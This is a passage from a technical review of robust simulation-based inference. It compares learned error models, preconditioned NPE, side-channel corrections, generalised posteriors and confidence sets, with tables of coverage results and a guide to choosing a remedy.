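Without labels, the user can model the difference between simulated and real data as noise. RNPE and noisy NPE, described earlier, fix the form of this noise in advance. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* estimates the noise from unlabelled real data instead. It assumes

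$$p(y\mid\theta)=\int \mathcal N\big(y;\,x,\Sigma\big)\,p(x\mid\theta)\,dx ,$$

where x is what the simulator would have produced and y is the real observation. The covariance Σ is either constant or a function of θ. Training adjusts Σ and the posterior network together to make the unlabelled data as probable as possible. It then fixes Σ, adds the learned noise to the simulations and trains the posterior network on them.

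The table gives the results with 100,000 simulations and 10,000 unlabelled observations. The first number in each cell is the coverage error, which is 0 for a calibrated estimator and negative for an overconfident one. The second is contraction, the reduction in the posterior's spread relative to the prior. Contraction is near 0 when the posterior is almost as wide as the prior and near 1 when it is much narrower.

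| Task and flaw | NPE | Noisy NPE | Learned noise, constant | Learned noise, depends on θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer cells, dead regions | −0.44, 0.74 | 0.00, 0.39 | −0.04, 0.48 | 0.00, 0.48 |
| Epidemic, delayed reports | −0.45, 0.93 | 0.09, 0.75 | 0.13, 0.84 | 0.05, 0.91 |
| Pendulum, extra noise | −0.45, 1.00 | −0.21, 0.65 | 0.16, 1.00 | 0.19, 1.00 |
| Star spectra, wrong prior | −0.29, 0.59 | −0.49, 0.34 | 0.02, 0.75 | 0.01, 0.55 |

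On the cancer task, noisy NPE matched the learned model's coverage but had wider posteriors. On the pendulum and star tasks, its noise had the wrong form, and its posteriors were wider but overconfident. Aligning summaries with an MMD penalty left the estimator overconfident on all four tasks, with coverage errors from −0.24 to −0.48.

Results for ordinary NPE on the epidemic task conflict. It is badly overconfident here, but Jang and colleagues found it slightly conservative, and Wehenkel and colleagues found that it did best of the methods they tried. The choice of summaries may explain the disagreement, since Ward and colleagues traced most of the damage to a single summary, the correlation between successive days. An improvement over NPE on this task is therefore weak evidence that a method is generally robust.

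The noise can be learned only as accurately as the unlabelled data allow. In the normal example at variance 5, the extra noise raises the variance of the sample mean across data sets from 25.01 to 25.05. With 10,000 data sets, that variance has a standard error of about 0.35, nearly ten times the increase. The estimated noise in the mean could easily be zero, which would give the interval 62% coverage, or several times too large, which would make the interval far wider than necessary. An error model for the 100 raw values, restricted to independent noise of equal size, would learn the extra variance from the scatter within each data set and give an interval of ±0.44 with 95% coverage.

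The model assumes that the errors average to zero, so it can add uncertainty but cannot move the posterior to correct a constant offset. It also cannot help when the simulated and real data already have the same distribution, as in the x = 0.5θ + e example, because the best fit is no noise. In the tests, coverage was poor with very few unlabelled observations, and performance was stable above about 100. When the simulator was correct, the intervals were slightly too wide.

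### Preconditioning for a single data set

A user with only one real data set cannot learn a noise distribution from many observations. Preconditioned robust NPE, from the 2026 paper by Kelly and colleagues, combines RNPE's fixed error model with training weights that favour simulations close to the observation. One way to compute the weights is with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that predict the parameters from the summaries. Each tree sorts the simulations into groups called leaves. A simulation gets weight only from trees that put it in the same leaf as the real data:

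$$w_i=\sum_{\text{trees}}\frac{\mathbf 1\{\text{simulation } i \text{ shares the observation's leaf}\}}{\text{number of simulations in that leaf}} .$$

Each split in a tree can use any summary, so one extreme value can exclude a simulation. Large leaves keep enough simulations for training. Alternatively, a short run of ABC can discard simulations far from the data. Both ways of weighting are safe for NPE, but Kelly and colleagues warn that they would distort a learned likelihood unless the user corrects for them.

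In the contaminated Weibull test described earlier, most of the improvement in coverage of the pseudo-true shape came from the error model, not the weighting. The method is most useful when a wide prior produces extreme simulations and only a few summaries are wrong. It must be retrained for every data set.

### Side-channel guidance

Users often know something about the conditions of each observation, such as which instrument took it or what instructions a participant received. The method of Arunkumar and colleagues uses this side information z to predict a correction δ(z), subtracts it from the data and passes the result to the unchanged network:

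$$\tilde q(\theta\mid y,z)=q\big(\theta\mid y-\delta(z)\big).$$

If instrument B always reads 0.5 high, for example, δ should be 0.5 for that instrument and zero for the others. This correction would restore coverage without widening the interval, but it would not help if instrument B were noisier but not biased.

To learn δ, the method needs the simulator's output at the inputs that produced each real observation. In most applications those inputs include the unknown θ, so the method depends indirectly on the true parameters. Arunkumar and colleagues had these pairs of simulated and real observations in their synthetic tests because they created the "real" data by altering simulations. They also offer a version that matches distributions within each condition, but this version cannot distinguish an instrument error from a real difference in θ between conditions.

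In a test with a complicated posterior, the method closed 94% of the gap between ordinary NPE and the same network with the exact correction. But that gap was small. A classifier could distinguish ordinary NPE's posterior from the correct one with 76% accuracy, and the exact correction reduced this only to 71%, so most of the error had another cause.

RoPE was about 90% accurate in this test, worse than NPE, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote their own version of RoPE and gave it only 12 real observations to pair, compared with 2,000 in the original study. With 200 observations, RoPE's accuracy fell to about 86%.

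On the epidemic task, the side channel closed 87% of the gap and a simplified RoPE closed more than 99%. The squared error was 40.4 for NPE, 4.55 with the side channel and 0.09 with RoPE, so the percentages understate the difference between the two methods.

The theory of Arunkumar and colleagues implies that uninformative side information does no harm on average if the correction is ideal. In a test with weak side information, errors in the learned correction made the result worse than NPE's by 36% of the gap. A variant that also adds uncertainty substantially improved predictions on real COVID-19 data but made no clear difference on reaction-time data. They judged these tests by predictive fit, which does not establish coverage of θ.

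### Intervals for a different target

If no correction for the real parameter is credible, the user can aim for valid intervals for the pseudo-true parameter instead. Generalised Bayesian inference replaces the likelihood with a loss D that measures how badly a parameter fits the data:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta\mid y)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,\exp\{-\eta\,D(\theta,y)\}.$$

The number η controls the width of the generalised posterior, which is the ordinary posterior when D is the negative log-likelihood and η = 1. Generalised posterior methods usually need to run a sampler for each data set, but Sun and colleagues train a network to return the posteriors directly.

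The posterior's robustness comes from the choice of loss. With a Gaussian kernel, replacing a fraction ε of the observations changes the squared MMD by at most 4ε at every θ, however extreme the new values are. For a fixed η, this bound limits how far contamination can shift the posterior, but it does not guarantee coverage.

To achieve coverage, the user has to choose η so that the posterior is as wide as the estimate's actual scatter. For one parameter and a log-likelihood loss, the right value is H/V, the ratio of the two large-sample quantities introduced earlier. In the normal example with variance 5, η is 0.2, which widens the 95% interval from ±0.20 to ±0.44. The table shows how the choice of loss affects the result when η is set correctly for each case, with a kernel width of 1 and outliers 8 above the real mean.

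| Real data | Log-likelihood loss: interval | Coverage of real mean | MMD loss: interval | Coverage of real mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | ±0.20 | 95% | ±0.21 | 95% |
| Variance 5 | ±0.44 | 95% | ±0.75 | 95% |
| Each value has a 10% chance of being an outlier | ±0.51 | about 13% | ±0.23 | 95% |

In the last row, both intervals cover their own pseudo-true mean 95% of the time. The log-likelihood's pseudo-true mean is 0.8 above the real mean, while MMD's is almost exactly equal to it, which is why MMD is the better loss for outliers. MMD is the worse loss for extra noise, as it was for minimum-distance summaries.

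A frequentist confidence set gives a firmer guarantee. *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025) constructs such sets for the pseudo-true value θ†, the parameter that minimises a chosen discrepancy. Over repeated data sets from the same real process, the set contains θ† at least 95% of the time, whether or not the simulator is correct.

One way to get this guarantee is to split the observations in half and compute an estimate θ̂ from the first half. For each candidate θ, a one-sided test on the second half checks whether θ fits significantly worse than θ̂, and the set keeps every θ that does not. By definition, θ† fits the real process at least as well as θ̂, so a 5% test wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. In the normal example at variance 5, with the log-likelihood as the measure of fit, the set is much wider than the best interval, at least ±1.04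 compared with ±0.44. The method also needs many independent observations at the same θ, which a single epidemic curve does not provide.

Ruhlmann and colleagues object that the pseudo-true parameter is generally not what a user wants when θ has a physical meaning. For example, with the instrument that reads 0.5 too high, a confidence set that is valid for the pseudo-true parameter would almost never contain the real mean, given enough data.

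### Choosing a remedy

Labels used to train or tune a correction cannot give a reliable measure of its coverage. A user with 100 labels might therefore use 50 for RoPE or flow matching and the other 50 for a conformal adjustment. With fewer than about 50 labels, it is usually better to use them all for conformal adjustment of the existing network.

| Available data | Suspected error | Remedy | What the intervals cover |
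|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 to 50 representative labels | any | Conformal adjustment, with signed errors if there are enough labels | real parameter, on average over data sets |
| About 100 labels and hundreds of unlabelled data sets | real data look different, but the prior is right | RoPE, then conformal adjustment | real parameter, on average over data sets |
| Hundreds of labels | several errors at once, or a wrong prior | Flow matching, then conformal adjustment | real parameter, on average over data sets |
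| Hundreds of unlabelled data sets | extra noise of a plausible form | Learned error model | real parameter, if the error model is right |
| One data set | a few bad summaries, or extreme simulations | Preconditioned robust NPE | no guarantee; good coverage of the pseudo-true parameter in one test |
| Known conditions for each observation, with matched simulations | a shift that depends on the conditions | Side-channel guidance | real parameter, if the shift is right and the posterior was otherwise calibrated |
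| Many independent observations at one θ | outliers | Generalised posterior with an MMD loss | pseudo-true parameter, if η is right |
| Many independent observations at one θ | unknown | Confidence set | pseudo-true parameter |
| Unlabelled data only | constant offset, or a changed relation between θ and the data | None; obtain labels or an independent limit on the error | — |
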